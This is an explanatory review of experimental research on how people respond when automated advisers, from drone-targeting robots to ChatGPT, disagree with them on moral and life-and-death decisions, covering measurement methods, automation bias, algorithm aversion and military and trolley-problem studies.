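# How people resolve disagreements with automated advisers when the stakes are moral

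## What counts as a disagreement with an adviser, and how it is measured

An automated adviser is a system that recommends a decision but leaves the final say to a person. It may be a chatbot, a robot, a software agent that drafts a policy analysis, or a program that shows a judge a risk score. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people use such advice, especially when it conflicts with their own judgement, because researchers learn little about its influence when it confirms what a person already thought. The conflict matters most when the decision could kill, cheat or wrong someone.

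*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a drone-warfare simulation. In each trial, participants saw eight grey images of possible targets for 650 milliseconds each. A symbol on each image marked the place as holding either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot agreed or disagreed. Participants then answered and rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

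Suppose a participant answers "civilians" with a confidence of 66, and the robot disagrees. The participant defers if they replace their answer with the robot's, "enemies". They resist if they take the robot's view into account but still answer "civilians". They ignore the advice if they answer exactly as they would have without it.

People who resist advice and people who ignore it both keep their original answer, so the confidence rating is needed to tell them apart. Someone who repeats "civilians" at 57 has given the robot's view some weight, while someone who repeats it at 66 apparently has not. In Holbrook and colleagues' two experiments, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed lost an average of 9.5 and 8.4 points of confidence, while people who kept an answer the robot agreed with gained about 16. Most of those who held out against the robot were therefore probably resisting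 its advice, not ignoring it. Some of the drop might have happened anyway, because they started with unusually high confidence, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people are asked again. An unchanged rating is also weak evidence that someone ignored the advice, since a person can consider advice carefully and find it worthless.

Deferring, in this sense, refers to the answer a person gives, whatever their reason for giving it. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish deferring, where people accept a view because of who or what gave it, from changing one's mind because the reasons hold up. Either can lead to a change of answer, so the broader sense is safer when an experiment has recorded only answers.

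### Two designs

The drone task follows a pattern that researchers call the judge-advisor system: answer, advice, answer again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical version, with a yes-or-no prediction and a seven-point confidence rating both before and after the advice. This design yields a switch rate:

switch rate = changes to the adviser's answer ÷ initial disagreements

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that the denominator excludes cases where person and system agreed from the start because those cases do not clearly signal reliance. Some studies also report an agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match the advice, which can give a very different impression of how heavily people rely on it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that ranged from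 diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. Their figures imply that final decisions matched the AI's answer about 76% of the time, but that people switched in about 29% of disagreements. Most of the matches came from people who had reached the AI's answer on their own.

The trials where the adviser agrees serve as a check, because they show how often people change an answer for reasons unrelated to the advice. In the drone task, people did this about 1% to 2% of the time, so the robot's disagreement caused nearly all the switching that followed it.

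The weakness of asking people twice, before and after they see the advice, is that they commit themselves to an answer first. Berger and colleagues found a strong tendency to stick with the initial judgement whether or not the AI was right. A doctor who sees the AI's reading from the outset has no earlier answer to stick to, so the switch rate may understate how much such a doctor relies on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, nonetheless finds that asking twice has become standard in recent work, because the better measures require a first answer for comparison.

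In the other common design, the advice comes first, and the experimenters compare groups that received opposite advice. Landes and colleagues did this in their first study, with 189 people in the United Kingdom and six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online. Some participants read four sentences in favour of keeping the promise, others read four in favour of taking the better price, and everyone then moved a slider between the selfish option (−50) and the altruistic one (50). Across the dilemmas, the two groups' answers differed by about 13 points.

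Nobody in that study answered before reading the advice, so it is impossible to tell which participants disagreed with it. Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups should have answered alike without advice, and the difference between them measures the advice's average effect. A difference of thirteen points could mean that everyone shifted slightly or that a few people reversed their answers. Without a third group that reads no advice, it is also impossible to tell which of the two messages changed people's answers. A switch rate and a difference between groups therefore measure different things, and one cannot be calculated from the other.

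### Questions with and without a right answer

Whether the image had carried the civilian symbol is a question of fact. The experimenters knew the answer and could score every response, though participants never learned it during the task. Whether to keep a promise to an uncle at a cost of $100 and whose lives a rescuer should save first are questions of value. Reasonable people answer such questions differently, and there is no answer key for scoring their responses.

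"Overreliance" has a clear meaning only for factual disagreements. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) computes it as the number of wrong final decisions made on wrong advice, divided by all cases of wrong advice. Underreliance is the matching figure for correct advice. Neither can be computed when there is no way to score the advice as right or wrong. On the laptop question, an experimenter can show that advice moved people, and even that it moved them in whichever direction it pointed. This is worrying because it means their answers depended partly on which message they happened to receive. But it does not show that anyone relied too much on the advice, since each message may have contained a consideration that its readers had overlooked and were right to weigh. Showing overreliance would require evidence of how people changed their minds, which a slider does not record.

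*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) notes that most studies of reliance use tasks with a verifiable answer, and that fewer examine settings without one.

Many real decisions involve both factual and moral questions. Deciding whether to keep a defendant in jail involves a factual question that nobody can answer yet, whether the defendant will be arrested again, and a moral question about how high a risk justifies detention. Experimenters sometimes set their own standard, for example by treating a hiring recommendation as bad if it discriminates by sex. This makes scoring possible, but the score is only as meaningful as the standard.

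### Scoring the reviewer

If there is a standard for judging the advice, the person who receives it can be thought of as a reviewer. In human-in-the-loop review, a person must approve, or may change, each automated recommendation. The European Union's AI Act requires some form of human oversight for high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the term "error detection" for the part of the overseer's job that involves identifying inadequate behaviour by the system and deciding whether to override it. An override is a final decision that goes against the recommendation.

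Two rates describe how well a reviewer distinguishes bad recommendations from sound ones. The catch rate is the share of bad recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of sound recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The override gap is the catch rate minus the false override rate. A gap of zero means that the reviewer is as likely to override a sound recommendation as a bad one.

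| Reviewer | Catch rate | False override rate | Override gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything (hypothetical) | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Rejects everything (hypothetical) | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin (hypothetical) | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| People in Berger and colleagues' data, disagreements only | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| The same people, all cases | 45% | 18% | 27 points |

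These people rejected 80% of the wrong advice, but only because they rejected most advice that contradicted them, including two thirds of the advice that was right. Their catch rate alone therefore overstates how well they could tell wrong advice from right.

The last row follows from the same data if we assume, as Berger and colleagues do in their model, that people keep an answer the AI shares. The AI was wrong in about 23 cases out of every 100. In 10 of those, the person had independently made the same mistake, so no disagreement prompted a second look, and the 80% applies only to the other 13. Some published rates are calculated over all the adviser's errors, and others only over those that led to a disagreement. The second kind will always overstate the share of errors caught by a reviewer who tends to make the same mistakes as the adviser.

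Berger and colleagues analyse the problem with signal detection theory, a set of tools for separating how well people discriminate from how readily they say yes. Their "hit rate" is the share of correct advice that people follow (34%) and their "false alarm rate" the share of wrong advice that people follow (20%). The difference is again 14 points, since following is the reverse of overriding. The theory turns the two rates into a measure of discrimination, d′, and a measure of reluctance, c:

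d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.43, where zero would mean no discrimination, and a c of about 0.63, where anything above zero means a leaning towards rejection. Curing the reluctance would not help the gap much. With the same d′ and a c of zero, the gap would rise only from 14 points to about 17. The main trouble is that people cannot tell which advice to reject.

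The override gap and accuracy are different measures, and one can be higher when the other is lower. When person and AI disagreed in these datasets, the AI was right about 62% of the time. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would have had a gap of zero but would have been right more often than the actual participants, who ended up right in about 52% of the disagreements. Always deferring works as long as the adviser is mostly right, but it offers no protection if the adviser goes wrong.

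An overseer can also catch a bad recommendation by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models act as overseers, counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the criterion that the bad recommendation violated. Most experiments with people can't apply a test this strict, so some of the catches they report will have come from general suspicion.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

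Two research traditions give opposite accounts of how people treat machine advice. One grew out of aviation and studies automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, is the classic demonstration. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a similar experiment in detail. Eighty students flew simulated flights that required them to watch gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew the aid could err and the gauges could not.

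The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, so they caught about 35% of the errors, and nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with about 84 for those without it, which is part of why automation bias persists.

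Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human to machine judgement even when the machine is as good or better. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In most of the paper's five studies, participants forecast how well business students had done on their course, then chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model was better throughout, and human forecasters made 15% to 29% more error on the student task. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

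Algorithm aversion is a narrower finding than its name suggests, because participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecaster. The aversion came from watching the model make mistakes. Participants also chose one adviser for a whole series of forecasts before seeing any of them. That choice does not necessarily predict what someone does when a particular recommendation contradicts their hunch. The two lines of research are more compatible than they seem, because Skitka's students faced a prompt in the middle of a busy task, while Dietvorst's participants had time to reflect on a track record.

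The aversion seems strong for moral decisions, at least when researchers ask people about it. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, had people rate, from 1 to 5, how permissible it was for a human or a computer to make life-and-death decisions. Human drivers scored 4.33 and a self-driving car's program 2.80. For parole, a committee scored 3.42 and a computer 1.80. Even when an operation saved a child from paralysis, people thought it less acceptable for a computer to have decided on it than for a human. Bigman and Gray trace much of this to the belief that machines cannot fully think or feel.

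People apparently object less to the machine when it only advises and a human makes the final decision. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on the child's operation. Four chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor after a recommendation from the computer.

How much a doctor's final say matters depends on what the doctor does when the computer disagrees, and people's opinions about machines may not predict that well. The students in Skitka's study estimated the aid's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, yet they followed its wrong prompts about two times in three. Landes and colleagues found that people rated a human adviser as more trustworthy than a language model but were no more persuaded by the human. People may say they distrust a machine's moral judgement and then act on it, and a questionnaire about trust would not reveal this.

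## Military simulations: uncertain targets and a war dilemma

Surveys suggest that most people would rather not let a machine decide who lives or dies. In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, a machine only advised people on such decisions, and they usually followed its advice when it disagreed with them.

Each participant completed 12 trials. The robot agreed with their first answer in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, whether or not they were right. It turned towards the images as though watching them, but had no software for interpreting them. Participants did not know this and got no feedback that might have revealed it. After participants answered a second time, the robot spoke again, for instance to repeat that it disagreed, and then they decided whether to fire.

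To make people take the simulation seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would go on to harm civilians, so refusing to fire would not protect the innocent. The robot introduced itself as a partner that could make mistakes and said the decisions were up to the participant.

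The first experiment had 135 undergraduates. About half sat near a life-sized humanoid robot, and the rest saw the same robot projected on a screen. The second had 423 American adults, with an average age of 42, who did the task online with one of three virtual robots.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch rate | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
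| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy of final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Initial confidence of people who then kept their answer | 66 | 67 |
| Initial confidence of people who then switched | 49 | 50 |

Participants who reversed a decision about whether to kill either fired on a place they had first identified as civilian or spared one they had first identified as hostile. They did so in about two thirds of their disagreements with the robot, but UC Merced's announcement of the results, *Study* (2024), reported that about two thirds of people let a robot change their minds. Each participant had six disagreements, so everyone might have switched four times, or two thirds of the participants might have switched every time and the rest never.

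Switching made participants much less accurate. In the first experiment, never switching would have given the right answer in about 72.1% of the disagreements, and always switching in only 27.9%, because there were two possible answers and abandoning a correct one always produced a mistake. Participants were right in 53.8%, not much better than chance. In the second experiment, they did worse than chance.

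The robot's advice was random, so it was right half the time overall, but much less often when it disagreed with someone, because people were usually right. A useless adviser does the most harm in these disagreements, and its overall accuracy would not show this.

Participants were more likely to switch to the robot's answer when their own first answer was wrong than when it was right, and those who switched had been less confident to begin with. After switching, their confidence did not rise in the first experiment and rose by only about four points in the second, so many of them were deciding whether to kill based on an answer they were unsure of.

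People also became more confident when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was as random as its disagreement. A switch rate does not measure this effect, because nobody changes an answer when the adviser agrees. But a commander who asked an operator how sure they were would get a misleading reply.

The robot's appearance mattered little. People switched about as often when the robot was projected as when it was in the room. In the second experiment, they switched in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a box-like machine that talked in the same way, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts as text. Conversation may therefore have raised the switching rate by three or four percentage points, but a human shape apparently didn't raise it further.

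In both experiments, participants were also less willing to change an initial answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies", and in the statistical models this difference was larger for the decision to fire than for the identification. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back. Although the experimenters had told participants that both kinds of mistake would lead to civilian deaths, people still seem to have wanted more evidence before killing than before sparing, so a moral preference seems to have affected their answers to a factual question.

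### Was it overtrust?

Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust, and in one sense it plainly was, since the participants relied heavily on a robot whose advice had no basis. But the word can also suggest that the participants were foolish, which is harder to show.

After the second experiment, participants rated their own and the robot's ability at the task from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). They gave the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85. Participants who rated the robot higher relative to themselves switched more often. They were wrong about the robot, but someone who believes an adviser is more capable than they are has a good reason to defer to it.

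Suppose that a person is right with probability p and the adviser with probability r, and that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the adviser is:

r(1 − p) ÷ [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

This is above one half whenever r is greater than p. Someone who thinks they are right 55% of the time and the robot is right 80% of the time should conclude that the robot is right in about 77% of their disagreements. With the true values from the first experiment, 72.1% for the person and 50% for the robot, the robot is right in 27.9% of disagreements. The reasoning is the same in both cases, and the first person goes wrong only because they start from false beliefs.

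When lives are at stake, people have good reason to check advice more carefully, but not necessarily to defer less. Participants could check the advice only against their memory of an image they had glimpsed. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best choice is the answer more likely to be right, however bad the mistakes are. If killing civilians is worse than sparing enemies, a person should want better than even odds that the targets are enemies before firing. The participants' reluctance to give up the answer "civilians" fits this.

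The robot disagreed with participants half the time, but this gave them little reason to conclude that it was useless. Holbrook and colleagues point out that one might have expected people to disregard such a robot, but a person who is guessing will disagree with any adviser about half the time, even a perfect one. A participant who somehow knew that they were right 72% of the time could have done a little better, because they would have expected a robot with 90% accuracy to disagree in about four trials out of 12, and it disagreed in six. Two extra disagreements are still weak evidence, and participants weren't nearly that sure of themselves, with an average initial confidence of about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100.

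Participants also had some reason to trust the robot. It said it was programmed to process such imagery, and in the first experiment it agreed with each participant's answer in a practice trial. Its warning that it could make mistakes was little guide to its reliability, since a very good adviser could truthfully say the same. Participants seem to have trusted the robot more than it deserved, but not obviously more than their evidence allowed.

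This defence calls for caution for two reasons. Participants rated the robot after the task, so some may have rated it highly to make sense of having followed it. The experiments also had no human adviser. People might have deferred just as often to a confident stranger, in which case their beliefs about machines would explain less than the ratings suggest.

If false beliefs are the main problem, telling people to be more sceptical in general is a crude remedy, because it would also make them reject good advice. They need to know how often the adviser is right and how often they are right themselves. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025), a later paper from the same line of research, proposes that AI systems should estimate how far their users overtrust them and counter it where necessary. That might help with a system that can accurately assess and report its own reliability.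 The robot in these experiments would have failed at it, since it had no measure of whether its advice was correct. A reviewer whose reasons for deferring are sensible but rest on a false belief will still miss a bad recommendation, which matters for any safeguard that depends on human review.

### People with military training

Holbrook and colleagues did not require participants to have military experience, and they say that the task does not resemble how armed forces detect threats. Trained people might have resisted the automated advice more often.

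*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of about the same age, from several countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs. In the easier trials, where all the features were visible, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8% of the time and the public about 18% of the time, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores.

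Both figures are far below the switch rates in the drone task, though they aren't strictly comparable. They appear to cover all cases of wrong advice, including those where the participant had already made the same mistake and had nothing to change. Military training cannot be the main explanation for the gap, because the untrained public also rarely followed wrong advice.

Training may explain some of the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets knew more about AI, and they switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still being tested. They made little distinction between AI and human advisers. People would behave roughly this way if they deferred to advisers because they thought them better. The public hardly responded to the information about testing. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets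 in 2025, and selection for West Point may matter as much as what the academy teaches.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they describe as algorithm aversion. The analysis covers 516 trials for the cadets, about the number of all the easier trials in which an AI gave advice. The 45% therefore seems to include many trials where the cadet already had the right answer and kept it, so it would be a mistake to read it as a false override rate.

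*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues published by the Australian Army Research Centre, went further and let people watch the target while they decided. The participants were trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each. In every clip a stranger appeared and produced an object, which was a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders required a positive identification of hostile intent, so the correct decision was to shoot strangers who produced a weapon and spare those who did not.

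Some clips had on-screen labels like those produced by vision AI, software that detects and names objects in a picture. A third of the 24 versions of the clips had correct labels, a third had incorrect labels and a third had none. The researchers also varied the stranger's clothing in one series and gender in the other. This made the study a choice experiment, which varies several features at once and estimates how much each one affects the decision.

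In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed clear footage to 54 trainees, who decided correctly 77.6% of the time. The labels had no significant effect. The researchers wondered whether the clips had been too easy, so they showed darker, blurrier versions to another 27 trainees. Accuracy fell to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to give the labels no significant weight, but warn against assuming that soldiers in a real battle would do the same.

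If that's right, the trainees ignored the advice instead of considering and resisting it. Their reports only partly fit this explanation. When the footage was blurred and the label was wrong, trainees said in 45% of responses that the label had a negative effect on their decision. They answered only once per clip, with any label already on the screen, so their answers can't show whether they had changed their minds.

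The sample was also small. For blurred footage of a person in military clothing with a rifle, the chance of a correct decision in the researchers' model was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with no label. Oddly, even a wrong label seemed to help. A difference of 17 points would matter a great deal in a real battle, but with 27 trainees it was not statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out that labels had a sizeable effect.

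Ignoring the labels was sensible in this experiment, since they were wrong as often as they were right. They were no more accurate than Holbrook and colleagues' robot, but here the trainees could see the mistakes. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first error, much as people in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies lost confidence in a forecasting model after watching it err.

But trainees were often wrong to trust their own eyes. In clear footage with an incorrect label, the model puts the chance of a correct decision about a person in military clothing at 94% if the person had a rifle and 32% if the person had a camera. Trainees would therefore have shot the person with the camera about two times in three. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape caused these mistakes. The model implies that a correct label would have raised the chance of a correct decision about that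 person only to about 35%. Trainees mostly felt that they had decided correctly even when they had not.

This suggests another explanation for the contrast with the drone task. People seem to resist a machine's advice when they think they can see the answer for themselves, whether or not they see it well. Kahn and colleagues' public sample fits this pattern, since its members identified only 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. Many of them would have done better by deferring to a reliable adviser, but they rarely changed their answers. Holbrook and colleagues' participants knew they had only a fading memory to go on.

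### Strikes that would kill civilians

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of these studies, reports two experiments with a replica of a real AI system for choosing military targets. The experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage to civilians and their property, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

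Shereshevsky and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have too readily assumed that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. The criticism is fair, since people often assume this without evidence. The result also fits the drone task, in which people were reluctant to give up the answer "civilians". In both cases, people resisted a machine more when following it might kill innocent people.

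However, soldiers can trust a machine less than they trust an intelligence officer and still trust it too much. To find out whether they do, an experimenter would have to include strikes that ought to be refused and count how many the soldiers approved. Extra detail made people as willing to act on the machine's intelligence as on a human's. This is an improvement if the intelligence is sound, but a danger if the detail merely makes a bad recommendation look well founded.

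Another weakness of all these experiments is that nobody could actually die. Holbrook and colleagues' participants said they took the task seriously, and their reluctance to fire on civilians supports this. Holbrook's laboratory has since used virtual reality to simulate emergencies such as fires, with heat and the smell of smoke. In one of these studies, according to UC Merced, over half of participants delayed their evacuation because a robot told them to stay. These simulations make the danger more vivid, but participants still knew it wasn't real.

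It isn't clear how real stakes would affect people's willingness to defer to a machine. They might think harder and stick to their own judgment more often, or they might defer more because following a machine lets them share the blame if something goes wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss this second possibility as "moral buffering". An experiment in which nobody dies gives people little guilt to escape, so it may underestimate how attractive deferring would be to a real gunner.

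### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

In the experiments so far, the adviser might have had information that the person lacked. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied a disagreement in which the adviser had no such advantage. They asked 62 US military cadets how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a war, and the cadets could see roughly how many people would die under each option.

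| Option | Who dies | Approximate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of the soldiers | 6 million |
| 2 | Most soldiers and some civilians | 6 million |
| 3 | A balance of soldiers and civilians | 5 million |
| 4 | Most civilians and some soldiers | 5 million |
| 5 | All of the civilians | 4 million |

As part of a course, the cadets had already worked for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Each cadet first chose an option without advice. They then read a recommendation from their assistant to minimise total deaths, which pointed to option 5, and chose again. Finally, they read the opposite recommendation, to minimise civilian deaths, which pointed to option 1, and chose a third time.

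After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets (48%) changed their choice, almost all towards the option it favoured. The median choice went from 2 to 3. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again, and the median returned to 2. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice.

At first, the robot moved 49% of its cadets and the human moved 48%, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. The cadets talked about the two advisers differently. One wrote that the robot was "a computer program and does not know moral correctness", while another dismissed the human adviser as an idiot. Doubts about whether a machine can understand morality apparently did not stop cadets from moving when the robot advised them.

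This deference differs from deference in the drone task. A robot can be better than a person at remembering which symbol was on an image. It is much less clear what it would mean for an adviser to be better at deciding how many soldiers should die to save a civilian, and the formula for weighing two people's accuracy does not apply. One could still defer to someone with better moral judgement if one could recognise it, but months of competent work with maps and targets are weak evidence of such judgement.

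The cadets may not have been deferring in this narrower sense. The recommendation drew attention to the total number of deaths, and some cadets may have decided that they had given that number too little weight. In the robot group, 49% mentioned total deaths or the success of the mission when explaining their second choice, and 22% did so when explaining their third. Mentions of protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Very few cadets in either group said that they were simply doing what the adviser told them. These explanations are hard to interpret because people can change an answer first and look for a reason afterwards. One cadet who changed their choice wrote of following the adviser's "request", which suggests that some took the advice as closer to an instruction.

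Tossell and colleagues describe the return after the second recommendation as a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after being led away from them. They see this as a protective mechanism, but the design can't show that. Most cadets started near the civilian end of the scale, and all received the recommendations in the same order, so the second recommendation pointed back towards where most of them had begun. Those cadets would have moved in the same direction whether they were returning to their own values or following the most recent advice.

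The final choices give some support to the second explanation. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had started, and only one ended up less so. Cadets who were only recovering their original views should have stopped when they got back to them. Tossell and colleagues say that nearly half of the 30 who first moved had integrated the new advice into a lasting change. But almost everyone who finished somewhere new had gone further in the direction of the latest recommendation, and there is little sign that the first one affected their final choice. The researchers also recorded that choice straight after the last advice, so nobody knows whether any change lasted even a day.

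A group that received the recommendations in the opposite order would help separate the two explanations. If cadets mainly return to their own values, those who hear the civilian-protecting advice first should then move back towards their starting point, even when the second recommendation is well past it. If they mainly follow the latest advice, they should finish closer to option 5.

The study also needed a group that answered three times without advice. Some people change their answer to a hard question merely because they are asked again, especially when there are five options and the middle ones are close together. In the drone task, the trials where the robot agreed showed that such changes were rare. Tossell and colleagues had no equivalent check, so the 48% is an upper limit on the share of cadets who changed their answer because of the first recommendation, unless it also kept some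 cadets from changing theirs. Nearly all the changes went in the same direction, so repeated asking is unlikely to explain most of them.

The study also cannot show what the three months of teamwork contributed, because it had no comparison group of cadets who were new to the adviser. One cadet could not remember who the human adviser was. Experiments on chatbot advice about sacrificial dilemmas suggest that a long acquaintance may not be necessary.

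## Chatbot advice on moral dilemmas

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* that people will follow moral advice from a chatbot after reading a single answer. They ran their experiment in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

A week before the experiment, the researchers asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They changed the wording and started a new conversation each time, and ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Each participant read one of these answers. The researchers told some participants that it came from a chatbot and others that it came from a moral adviser.

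Participants then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

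The advice reversed the majority view of the bridge version. Among participants who read ChatGPT's advice to push, 63% thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice not to. When the advice supposedly came from a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice also shifted judgements about the switch.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. This could be accurate, because the 38-percentage-point difference that ChatGPT's advice produced on the bridge version could happen if about 19% of the people in each group had changed their minds. Participants' estimates of what they would have said without advice are better evidence. If they could discount the advice's influence, these imagined judgements should have been much the same whichever advice they had read. In three of the four comparisons, the imagined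 judgements differed about as much as the real ones did. In the fourth, which involved the moral adviser's advice about the bridge, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Many participants had apparently adopted the advice as their own opinion without noticing. They also believed they were less easily influenced than other people, since only 67% said the other participants would have made the same judgements without advice.

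The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. They had registered this rule in advance, and it makes sense to study people who took in what they read, but the rule may exaggerate the effect. Someone who skimmed the transcript might assume that the advice agreed with their own view. They would then pass the check only if it did, so they would enter the analysis only when they seemed to have followed the advice. An analysis of all 1,851 people would show how much this matters.

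### Advice without reasons

ChatGPT's answers contained arguments as well as recommendations, and the arguments might have convinced people. To test this, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, repeated the bridge version with 1,269 people who passed the same kind of check. About half of them saw only the recommendation, without the supporting sentences.

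| Adviser and advice | Think pushing is right, if advised to push | Think pushing is right, if advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The recommendations worked at least as well without reasons. The study was fairly large, so the null result is probably not due to a small sample. A rough calculation from the percentages and group sizes suggests that reasons are unlikely to have widened the difference by more than about three percentage points.

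Krügel and colleagues think that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Both options are bad and choosing between them is unpleasant, so people accept any recommendation that spares them the effort, then look for a justification. The evidence for this last step comes from participants' ratings after their judgements, on a scale from 0 to 6. Among those who followed advice that came with reasons, people advised by ChatGPT rated their adviser's moral authority lower than people advised by the moral adviser did (2.79 against 3.19). But they found the advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.79), although the text was identical. Krügel and colleagues infer that people who could not point to a chatbot's authority persuaded themselves that its argument was good.

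Another explanation fits the ratings equally well. Some people may follow a moral adviser on authority alone but follow a chatbot only if its advice seems plausible. ChatGPT's followers would then include fewer people who found the advice weak, so their average plausibility rating would be higher even without self-deception. Krügel and colleagues argue that such a difference could arise only if random assignment had failed, but random assignment makes the full groups comparable, and the people in each group who chose to follow the advice may still differ. When the advice included reasons, slightly fewer people followed ChatGPT than the moral adviser, as this explanation would predict.

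These experiments did not measure whether the dilemma distressed people or whether advice relieved them. Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, provides some indirect evidence from two studies with a total of 1,925 people. Those with a stronger "fear of invalidity", a tendency to worry about making the wrong decision, were more likely to follow advice from both ChatGPT and experts, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. This supports the idea that people follow advice to escape a dilemma. However, decisions based on negative emotions were among the hardest to influence, even though people should be keenest to escape those. The final version of Krügel and colleagues' paper, *Justification optional*, suggests more cautiously that advice might offer an easy way out.

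A more basic problem is that participants can think of the arguments themselves even when the advice omits them. Anyone who reads the bridge dilemma knows that five lives are at stake and that pushing the stranger would kill him. A bare recommendation to push might lead people to reconsider the five lives. The experiment shows that ChatGPT's arguments added little or nothing, but people may still have changed their minds because of reasons they thought of themselves.

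### Taking an adviser's word for it

Landes and colleagues' three studies are mainly about the difference between deferring to someone and being persuaded by their reasons. When a physicist says that there are more than four phases of matter, most people believe it because a physicist said so. This is deference in the narrow sense that Landes and colleagues use. Now suppose someone wants to buy an expensive mountain bike and a friend objects. The friend may know nothing about bikes, but points out that the buyer only needs to ride five flat, paved miles to work. The buyer can see for themselves that this is a good point, and it would be just as good coming from someone they distrusted.

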